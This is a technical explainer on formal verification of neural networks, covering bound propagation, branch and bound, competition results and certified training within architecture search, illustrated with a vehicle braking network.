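A verifier can often prove that a finished network satisfies a property if the network is small or the property concerns a narrow range of inputs. It calculates limits on the network's output over a whole region of inputs instead of testing sample points, so it doesn't miss failures confined to a tiny part of that region. But in the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

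### The verification problem

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the problem for a network $N$, a precondition $\phi$ and a postcondition $\psi$. The verifier must prove

$$\forall x:\quad x \models \phi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \models \psi$$

or give a counterexample. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The braking formula has this form, and it holds if the margin $g(d,v)$, the "brake" score minus the "hold" score, is positive throughout the region. The verifier therefore needs a number above zero that $g$ never falls below.

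There are three possible answers:

- Proved: the margin is positive at every point of the region.
- Counterexample: the verifier returns an input that violates the property, such as a distance of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second. Anyone can check it by running the network once.
- Unknown: the bounds were too loose, or time ran out. The network may be safe or unsafe.

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. Brix and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample does not show that a property holds, so a program that only searches for counterexamples can never return a proof.

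### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network layer by layer. It finds the lowest value of a weighted sum by taking the lower end of the range for every input with a positive weight and the upper end for every input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. For the margin $-d+v+15.1$ from the earlier example, the lowest value is $-20+5+15.1=0.1$, which proves the braking formula for that network.

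With hidden layers, the ranges are usually too wide. Take an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. It is true because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. But interval analysis treats the two ReLUs as independent, although only one of them can be positive at a time. Each ReLU can take any value from 0 to 1, so the analysis proves only $y \le 2$ and returns "unknown".

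Splitting the range at $x=0$ solves the problem. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so $y \le 1$. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first is 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so again $y \le 1$. The two halves cover every input, so the property is proved.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can also avoid the loss by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. CROWN, a method that gave its name to a family of verifiers, encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$:

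$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. A ReLU needs this approximation only if its input can have either sign, in which case it is called unstable. If the sign is known, the ReLU is exactly linear.

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Their sum is 1, since the two $x$ terms cancel, so linear relaxation proves $y \le 1.5$ without any split.

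It does not always succeed. The network

$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to ½ and then stays level. To prove $r \le 0.6$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, the verifier combines the upper line of the first ReLU with the lower line of the second:

$$r \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \lambda\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the highest value of the right side is 1, and with $\lambda=1$ it is 1.5. The best choice, $\lambda=\tfrac12$, gives 0.75, which still leaves the property unproved. An extension called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tune a separate slope for each unstable ReLU.

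### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, a complete verifier divides the problem and tries again. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem. If it is positive, the property is proved.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and create two subproblems, one in which its input is negative and one in which it isn't.
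3. Calculate bounds for both. Discard a subproblem once its bound is positive, and split it again if not.
4. If no subproblems remain, the property is proved. If a subproblem has fixed the sign of every ReLU and still fails, the property is false.

One split on the second ReLU is enough to prove $r \le 0.6$. If $x \ge \tfrac12$, both ReLUs are active and $r = x-(x-\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$. If $x < \tfrac12$, the second ReLU is zero and the first is below $\tfrac12$, so $r < \tfrac12$.

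Each split can double the number of subproblems, so a network with $K$ unstable ReLUs can require up to $2^K$ at the last level. Good bounds usually end most branches early. Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 subproblems for a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits and 2,535 for a four-layer one. They found that the bound nearly always improves with each split, so their method fixes several ReLUs at once and searches for the point where the bound turns positive instead of calculating the bound after every split. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems, but the worst case is still exponential.

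Much of the progress in verification has come from hardware. According to Brix and colleagues, every team in the first verification competition, in 2020, ran its tool on CPUs. By 2022 the top three teams all used GPUs and branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the methods described here and can calculate bounds for hundreds of thousands of subproblems at once.

### Why some proofs take exponential time

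Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so it is as hard as thousands of well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to the *Reluplex* paper, which converts a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause offers three alternatives.

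To see how a network can express this, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" fails only if $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$. The unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3)$$

equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if no clause fails. Inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, and a second output must rule these out. It adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

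Conversely, verification is no harder than the other problems in this class. Given the right sign for every ReLU, the network is linear, and a standard method finds the counterexample efficiently. Finding those signs is difficult because 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of signs, a 91-digit number.

This result concerns the worst case. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and that three tools solved all 100. Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. In a braking network with one hidden layer of 64 units, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of distance and speed. Sixty-four lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, so nearly all of the $2^{64}$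 on/off combinations never occur.

### The 2025 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the annual competition, in Lisbon. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The tools were tested on 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. Each benchmark is a set of queries, and each query consists of a trained network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark could total at most six hours, and the stated limits for single queries ranged from 20 to 480 seconds.

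α,β-CROWN won. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That share depends heavily on one benchmark of 1,080 queries about very small networks. Without it, the share is 92%. All 124 queries that the winner left open concerned image classifiers. The table shows its results on a selection of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights and other parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
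|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| Small vision transformers (extended) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier (extended) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

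The designers of several benchmarks removed easy queries, so these percentages aren't success rates for typical networks. In the two photograph benchmarks and the transformer benchmark, they excluded queries that plain CROWN or a similar method could prove. The largest network, VGG16, had only 18 queries, and some of them allowed only one pixel to change.

The aircraft networks are the best guide to the braking example. They have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. In the original study, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The largest braking network has a similar number of weights, fewer ReLUs and only two inputs, so a carmaker can reasonably expect a current verifier to decide the braking formula for all 200 candidates, probably within minutes each.

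### When verifiers disagree

A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. In the competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply the input that caused it, and the organisers ran the network on that input. This check can't catch a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample.

One benchmark addresses this gap with 50 queries in which the designers hid a counterexample, so a correct tool cannot report a proof for any of them. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and reported 12 other properties as proved. CORA, in fourth place, found none and reported 18 as proved.

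The number of wrong answers also depends on how strictly the organisers check a counterexample, because rounding can make an input violate a property on one processor and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore counted wrong answers in two ways for the regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact violation required | Wrong answers, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
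| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as unsound. On the photographs in 100 classes, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties and ranked first under the exact count. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV's 19 errors probably came from its sampling method, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees.

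A carmaker shouldn't rely on a "proved" result from a single tool. Running a second verifier built on a different method is an easy precaution. A stronger one would be a written proof that a small, separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal for the competition.

### What 2026 tools can handle

Recent tools can verify a network together with the system it controls. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines a controller and the equations of the machine it steers into one graph of operations, and the verifier bounds the graph's output. In the braking example, the verifier can then be used to check the more useful requirement that the car stop in time. It bounds the distance and speed after one time step, then uses these ranges as the input for the next. Each step adds some overestimation, so a proof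 over a long braking manoeuvre is harder than one over a single decision.

Verification now also covers more types of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends NNV to networks that process graphs, videos and three-dimensional medical images. The tool can also treat a network's weights as uncertain. In a digit classifier whose weights in one layer could shift by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, it proved that the classification of 69 of 100 images would not change, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Uncertainty in several layers or in a wide one makes the calculation much slower.

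For large networks, exact analysis can still take too long, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. For such cases, Tumlin and colleagues offer a mode that runs the network on samples and gives a statistical guarantee. This can be useful, but it has the limits of testing.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, which took about 27 gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting the calculation across two GPUs halved the memory needed on each, but gave much looser bounds in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights gave the same bounds as a single GPU, but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

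Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. The model that the DASH search redesigns has about 3 billion weights and 36 layers of attention. The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible.

### How the architecture affects the proof

Depth makes proofs harder because errors in the bounds accumulate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next adds these results. The outcome is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. In a deep network, this widening repeats from layer to layer. When they used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, the final bound moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by 792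 in a six-layer one, which made it too loose to use in a proof.

Width adds ReLUs that the verifier may have to split, and it increases the memory needed. But only unstable ReLUs cause trouble, so a wide network with few of them can be easier to verify than a narrow one with many. Even two networks that compute the same function can differ. If $x$ lies between 0 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is stable and equals $x$ exactly. The expression

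$$1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

also equals $x$, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. With slopes of ½, linear relaxation shows only that the result is within ½ of $x$. One of the extended benchmarks in the 2025 competition uses the same principle to rewrite networks from earlier rounds, replacing stable units with unstable ones without changing what the network computes. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that benchmark, which included the originals.

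The activation function also affects how exact the bounds can be. After enough splits, a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and the bounds on each piece can be exact. A sigmoid or tanh unit follows a curve, so a straight-line approximation always leaves a gap, though further splits shrink the gap.

Attention layers are harder still because they multiply values that all depend on the input. If $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, their product $ab$ is 0 at $a=b=0$, but any linear lower bound that is valid over the whole range must be −1 or less at that point, and any linear upper bound must be 1 or more. The layer then applies softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one and requires further approximations. These difficulties probably explain part of the low share of queries solved for the vision transformers, although their benchmark also lowered that share by leaving out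 the easiest queries.

Architecture search therefore affects how difficult the later proof will be, even if its score measures only accuracy. A search that adds layers to gain a tenth of a point of accuracy can return a network that no tool can verify in the time available. Training also affects the difficulty, as the large differences between random seeds in Le and Cao's experiment showed. Engineers can train or search for networks that are easier to verify.

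### A proof covers only its specification

Most published proofs about image classifiers concern small changes to particular test images. In the competition's vision transformer benchmark, every colour value in a photograph could change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof for a photograph of a car covers every such change to it, but not another photograph of the same car taken a second later, since a slight movement or a passing cloud changes many pixels by more than one step.

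Some specifications describe more realistic changes. The MetaRoom benchmark covers changes in the view of an indoor scene as the camera moves, but its published examples allow the camera to shift by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by only 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof then applies to the distortions this second network can generate, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

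The sentence benchmark shows that a specification can be both too narrow and too broad. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the result. The designers generated several rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box containing their numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found may be harmless. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

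Researchers often summarise proofs about images as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any allowed change. This share can't exceed ordinary accuracy, which was only about 60% for the vision transformers. It is also measured on a sample, so it doesn't identify which new photographs will be safe.

Specifications that cover an entire region avoid this dependence on test images. The competition's safety certificates had to hold at every point of a bounded state space, and α,β-CROWN decided all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These proofs still assume that the model's equations describe the real machine. The braking formula also covers a whole region, but it requires nothing at 20.1 metres, so a network that advises "hold" there at 30 metres per second can still pass.

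## Can the search itself look for networks that can be proved safe?

A search can reject every candidate that a verifier fails to prove safe, or it can add a certified bound to each candidate's score. Either way, the guarantee comes from the final verification, which has to cover the exact weights that are deployed. The main obstacle is computing time.

### The cost of verifying every candidate

The braking formula needs only one query per candidate. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, 200 candidates take at most 17 hours. Proofs about small changes to images need one query per test image, so they cost far more. With 100 images per candidate, the worst case on one machine is

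$$200 \times 100 \times 300\ \text{seconds} = 6{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 69\ \text{days}.$$

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use quick bounds during the search and a complete verifier only at the end. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound, so the share of images on which they prove a network safe never overstates its certified accuracy. But they can underestimate some networks more than others. If quick bounds prove network A safe on 40 images and network B on 35, but a complete verifier would prove A safe on 45 and B on 60, the search drops B, the better network.

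A shorter time limit for the final verification also saves time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per query for one set of image classifiers without changing their conclusions. The total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for one training method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but the reductions in these two examples are about six- and sevenfold.

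Another approach is to drop weak candidates early. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) does this with a race. The verifier checks all candidates on one image, then on the next, and the race drops any candidate with fewer proofs than the leader. For 31 trained networks that classify handwritten digits, with 100 images each, the race took 13 hours instead of 1,381. For 27 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it took 13 hours instead of 558. Both races selected the network with the highest certified accuracy.

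Such a strict rule can easily drop the best candidate. Suppose one network is provably robust on 80% of images and another on 60%, independently of each other. The race between them ends at the first image where their results differ. Only the worse network is provably robust on a given image with probability $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and only the better one with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, so the worse network wins the race 27% of the time. With images in random order, König's race on CIFAR-10 always ended with a suboptimal network.

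The successful races started each network on the images where its two highest scores were closest, since a small change is most likely to alter the answer there. This order is a heuristic. The test was also fairly easy, because 12 of the 31 digit networks and 15 of the 27 others had no provably robust images. Candidates in an architecture search are often more alike, so the saving would probably be smaller.

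A verifier can also reuse work between similar queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that stores each combination of active and inactive ReLUs it has ruled out. The combination stays ruled out in any narrower query about the same network, such as one about half of the original region. This made verification 1.35 times as fast in one task and 1.92 times as fast in another.

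The stored combinations don't carry over to other candidates. For example, the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ can never both be active. But if another network has $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-x)$ as its second unit, both are active for $x$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and a verifier that relied on the old result could miss a counterexample there.

A correct proof needs no adjustment for the number of candidates, unlike a statistical test. But searching through many candidates makes it more likely that a verifier's mistake will let an unsafe network through. If all 200 candidates are unsafe and the verifier wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 0.5%, there is a 63% chance that it will approve at least one, and the search would then select an unsafe network. A second verifier is therefore even more important after a search than for a single network.

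### Certified bounds in a gradient-based search

Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, built certified bounds into a DARTS-type search over blended operations. They first calculate linear bounds for every building block, such as a convolution or a pooling operation. If a block's output lies between $L$ and $U$ and its share in the blend is $\theta$, its contribution lies between $\theta L$ and $\theta U$. Combining these ranges from block to block gives a lower bound $R$ for the whole blended network. The search then minimises

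$$L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta, w^*(\theta)\big) - \gamma\, R\big(\theta, w^*(\theta)\big),$$

where $\gamma$, set to 0.01, controls how much the bound counts against the validation loss.

The bound therefore applies to the blend, which the search later discards. Suppose a network has one connection with two operations. The first alone gives a safety margin between 2 and 3, and the second alone gives one between −1 and 4. With shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the margin of the blend is at least $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 0.2$, which proves the blend safe. The search keeps the second operation because its share is larger, but that operation alone may have a margin as low as −1.

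After the search, DSRNA also stacks 20 copies of the cell instead of 8 and trains the resulting network from scratch for 600 passes through the data. No bound from the search holds for this final network, so the paper's claim of "strong guarantees in obtaining robust architectures" is overstated.

Hosseini and colleagues also calculated certified bounds for the architectures selected by each search. On CIFAR-10, the average change that provably left the answer the same was 0.0049 per colour value for their method, compared with 0.0040 for the best earlier method. This was a small improvement in 2020, from about 1 step to 1¼ on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

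A second version of DSRNA replaced the certified bound with an estimate based on how steeply the network's outputs change around each validation image. It reached 0.0048 with much less computation, so using certified bounds during the search added almost nothing to the provable robustness of the network it found.

### Certified training and its tuning

Certified training influences the weights by adding a verifier's bound to the training loss. For the braking network with the margin $-d+v+b$, the lowest margin in the specified region is $b-15$. Ordinary training fits $b$ to the examples and may end with $b=14.9$, which makes the lowest margin $-0.1$. Certified training also penalises a negative bound, which pushes $b$ above 15.

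The basic method, IBP, uses interval bounds and minimises

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss calculated from the bounds, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. More weight on $L_{\text{ver}}$ usually raises certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy.

Later methods change one of the two parts. CROWN-IBP uses linear relaxation for the final bound. MTL-IBP replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on images that an attack has altered. SABR calculates bounds only for a small box around the altered image, which leaves out most of the permitted changes. SABR's training loss is therefore unsound, but this doesn't weaken the final proofs, because the verifier later covers every permitted change.

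Since the two accuracies conflict, no single setting is best. Kaulen and colleagues look for a Pareto front, the set of settings where neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. They use Bayesian optimisation, with a Gaussian process for each accuracy, and try the setting that should enlarge the front the most.

For example, suppose the front contains a network with 80% accuracy and 55% certified accuracy, and another with 75% and 62%. A third network with 78% and 60% would add a rectangle of $(78-75)\times(60-55)=15$ square points to the area below the front. A network with 79% and 54% would add nothing, because the first network is better on both measures.

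They ran three searches of 100 trials each for every training method and benchmark. Quick bounds estimated certified accuracy during the search, and α,β-CROWN then verified the settings on the front, or one setting from each group of similar ones. All networks in the main experiments had the same architecture, so the search tuned only training settings such as $\kappa$ and the learning rate. The table lists the methods that did best at each end of the combined front.

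| Benchmark and permitted change | Best at higher accuracy | Best at higher certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP, by a small margin |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP and CROWN-IBP | SABR and MTL-IBP |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP |

Earlier papers had compared the methods at single settings, which exaggerated the progress of the newer ones. With equal tuning, CROWN-IBP improved on the best published accuracy by nearly 6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and the oldest was among the best for users who care more about ordinary accuracy. A team should therefore decide how much accuracy it can give up before it chooses a method.

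The reported figures are too optimistic for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate validation images from CIFAR-10, every front was worse. Part of the drop may come from having less training data, since they took the validation images from the training set. The proofs about the test images remain valid, but proofs would cover a smaller share of new images.

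*VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2024) chooses part of the network's structure during certified training. It starts with a large, untrained network and a limit on the number of weights, and activates a random part of the network within that limit. Each training step also updates the inactive filters and units, so they can become active again. At regular intervals, it sets the filters and units with the smallest weights to zero until the network is back within the limit. At the end, it deletes the zeroed filters and units.

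Deleting a filter whose weights are all zero does not change what the network computes, and VeriCompress does no training afterwards. A proof about the trained network therefore also holds for the smaller deployed network, which is an advantage over DSRNA.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the full seven-layer network had 66.3% accuracy and 47.0% certified accuracy. A version with a tenth of the weights had 55.1% and 43.8%, so accuracy fell by 11 points but certified accuracy fell by only 3. Kaur and colleagues observed that certified training leaves many weights close to zero, which helps explain why so many can be removed. However, a preset formula determines how much of each layer remains, so the method mostly chooses which filters to keep and has little influence on layer sizes.

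### Alternating training and verification

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses failed proofs to improve the training data. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, repeat four steps:

1. Train a network on the data.
2. Ask a verifier for inputs on which the network violates the property. If none exist, stop.
3. For each counterexample, find the smallest change to the outputs that satisfies the property.
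4. Add the corrected examples and some nearby ones to the data, and return to step 1 with new random weights.

For the braking network with the margin $-d+v+14.9$, the verifier could return the corner $d=20$, $v=5$, where "hold" leads by 0.1. The smallest correction raises the "brake" score and lowers the "hold" score by 0.05 each, plus a tiny amount to break the tie.

Zavatteri and colleagues tested the loop on networks that rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are. One property required mopping to be rated the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. About 2% of the data described such a situation, and three quarters of those examples violated the property, so training on them pushed the networks towards violating it. The loop still produced a network proved to satisfy the property for all five architectures at all three learning rates. This took 16 to 65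 rounds and had little effect on the test loss.

The results for a second property, which compares the ratings in two different scenes, varied much more. The fastest run took 2 rounds and 43 seconds, while the slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours. In the slowest run, test loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. The loop had added about 118,000 examples to an original training set of 8,840, so the corrections probably outweighed the original data. Training took up over 99% of that run, so faster verification would hardly have shortened it. The same architecture needed only 9 rounds at a higher learning rate, so anyone who combines this loop with architecture search should tune the learning rate too.

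If the loop stops because the verifier finds no counterexample, the property is proved. But the loop may never stop. Suppose the output must be positive for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Each new network could be positive at all the examples collected so far and still dip below zero in a narrow gap between two of them. Three ReLUs are enough to produce such a dip, so even a small network could fail in a new place every time.

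Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may run forever, but argue briefly that it ends with high probability, leaving a fuller analysis to later work. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property and that, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough. This is not convincing, because the loop never enlarges the network, and training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. The learning theory also limits the error rate on random examples, but the counterexamples are not random, and the property must hold at every point.

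A stronger assumption would guarantee an end. Suppose that every retrained network satisfies the property within a distance $r$ of each corrected example. New counterexamples must then be at least $r$ away from all earlier ones, and only a finite number of such points fit into a bounded region. The braking region measures 20 metres by 25 metres per second. With $r = 1$, counting a metre and a metre per second as one unit each, circles of radius ½ around the counterexamples do not overlap. Their number is therefore at most

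$$\frac{21 \times 26}{\pi/4} \approx 695.$$

Such a limit would be extremely large for the robot's 28 inputs, and ordinary training does not ensure any fixed $r$. In practice the loop needs a budget, and a run that uses it up returns no proved network.

### Searching for resistance to known attacks

Many searches for robust architectures use an attack instead of a verifier. The attack looks for a small change that makes the network misclassify an image. If it fails, a stronger attack may still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the share of images the network classifies robustly. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on that share.

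Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, use an evolutionary search with a simple attack called FGSM. It changes every colour value by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The score combines the accuracy on unchanged images, $C$, with the share $A$ of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack:

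$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2 A}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, values of 87% and 33% give a score of 48%. The search must guard against networks that give the same answer to every image. Such a network has only 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, but all its correct answers stay correct under attack. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that gives one answer to more than 90% of the images. The braking search needs a similar safeguard against a network that always advises braking.

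They deliberately chose a weak attack because candidates receive only ordinary training during the search. A stronger attack would probably reduce the accuracy of all of them to almost zero, leaving no differences to select on. Accuracy under a weak attack is a sensible guide for the search, but it is a poor measure of safety. The best network had 33% accuracy under FGSM and 87% on unchanged images. Longer ordinary training raised these figures to 47% and 93%. After adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, it had about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, a collection of stronger attacks. These results don't prove that the network can resist every possible attack on even a single image.

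Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201. The most robust one had 79.4% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% under PGD, a multi-step attack that could change each colour value by up to eight steps. DSRNA's reported accuracies are much higher, at 97.4% on unchanged images and 60% under a similar attack. The search spaces differ, but the gap is large enough to treat DSRNA's attack results with caution.

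The benchmark also suggests that running attacks during the search may help very little. An evolutionary search guided by ordinary accuracy found architectures that averaged 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.8% when PGD guided the search.

Wu and colleagues add a theory of how the architecture affects robust accuracy. It uses the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x'),$$

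which measures how similarly a small change in the weights affects the outputs for two inputs. If two training examples have different answers but almost the same gradients, the matrix of all $K$ values has an eigenvalue close to zero, and the network has trouble telling the examples apart. The theory combines kernels for original and attacked inputs and gives a lower limit for the smallest eigenvalue. It covers search spaces with different activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes.

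Such a result can help rank architectures before training. But it describes average accuracy in very wide networks, so it cannot prove that a particular trained network satisfies the braking formula.

### Does a high certified score survive retraining?

Retraining a network invalidates its proof, but the same architecture might again reach high certified accuracy. None of these studies measured certified accuracy both before and after retraining the selected architecture, so the evidence is indirect.

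Wu and colleagues compared how architectures rank after ordinary and after adversarial training. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Accuracy under PGD, a strong attack, was a poor guide to how architectures would rank after the other kind of training, with a correlation of only 0.38. Ordinary accuracy predicted PGD accuracy after adversarial training much better, with a correlation of 0.97. Accuracy under FGSM, a weaker attack, reached 0.94, which supports the use of a weak attack in NERO-Net.

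Le and Cao's experiment, which changed only the random seed, bears more directly on certified scores. Its scores had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten will be about 99%, but retraining that network with a new seed will give about 54% on average. A search that picks the highest certified score after ordinary training may therefore be picking mostly a lucky seed.

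Certified training seems to give much steadier results. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the error bars for certified accuracy across three seeds ranged from 0.15 to 4.4 points. The comparison is rough because Le and Cao used different datasets and verifiers. But a network with a high certified score will probably score high again if its final training uses the same certified loss, and is much less likely to do so after ordinary training.

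The carmaker can avoid this uncertainty for the braking network by verifying all 200 trained networks, choosing the most accurate one that has a proof, and deploying exactly those weights. If it later retrains the network, a new proof takes only one query.

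## Can the search space be built so that every candidate has the property?

The search space can be built this way for a few properties. If a layer's design makes the property true for all possible weights, every candidate containing that layer has the property, and retraining can't break the guarantee. But most properties that designers know how to build in are weaker than a safety requirement, and some reduce accuracy.

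### Property-guided synthesis

*Neural Architecture Search using Property Guided Synthesis* (Jin, Phothilimthana and Roy, 2022) presents αNAS, an evolutionary search that changes a network's properties instead of its individual operations. At each step, it picks a random part of the current network, computes three properties of that part, alters them, builds a new part with the altered properties and swaps it in.

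- **Shape** is the size of the output for a given size of input.
- **Depth** is the largest number of alternating linear and nonlinear operations on any path through the part. Two linear layers followed by a ReLU have depth 2.
- **Mixing** describes which inputs can influence an output. Along the width of an image, for example, one output may depend on no position, one, several or all of them.

αNAS computes the properties of a chain without running it on data. It stores the properties of each operation and combines them by fixed rules. A layer that treats each pixel separately has mixing "one" along the width, and a 3×3 convolution has "several". The rule for a chain takes the larger of the two, provided that both operations pass something on, so the combination has "several". Two 3×3 convolutions also get "several", although on an image five pixels wide the central output actually depends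 on all five positions. Such an underestimate does no harm, because a part satisfies a requirement if it has at least the required value.

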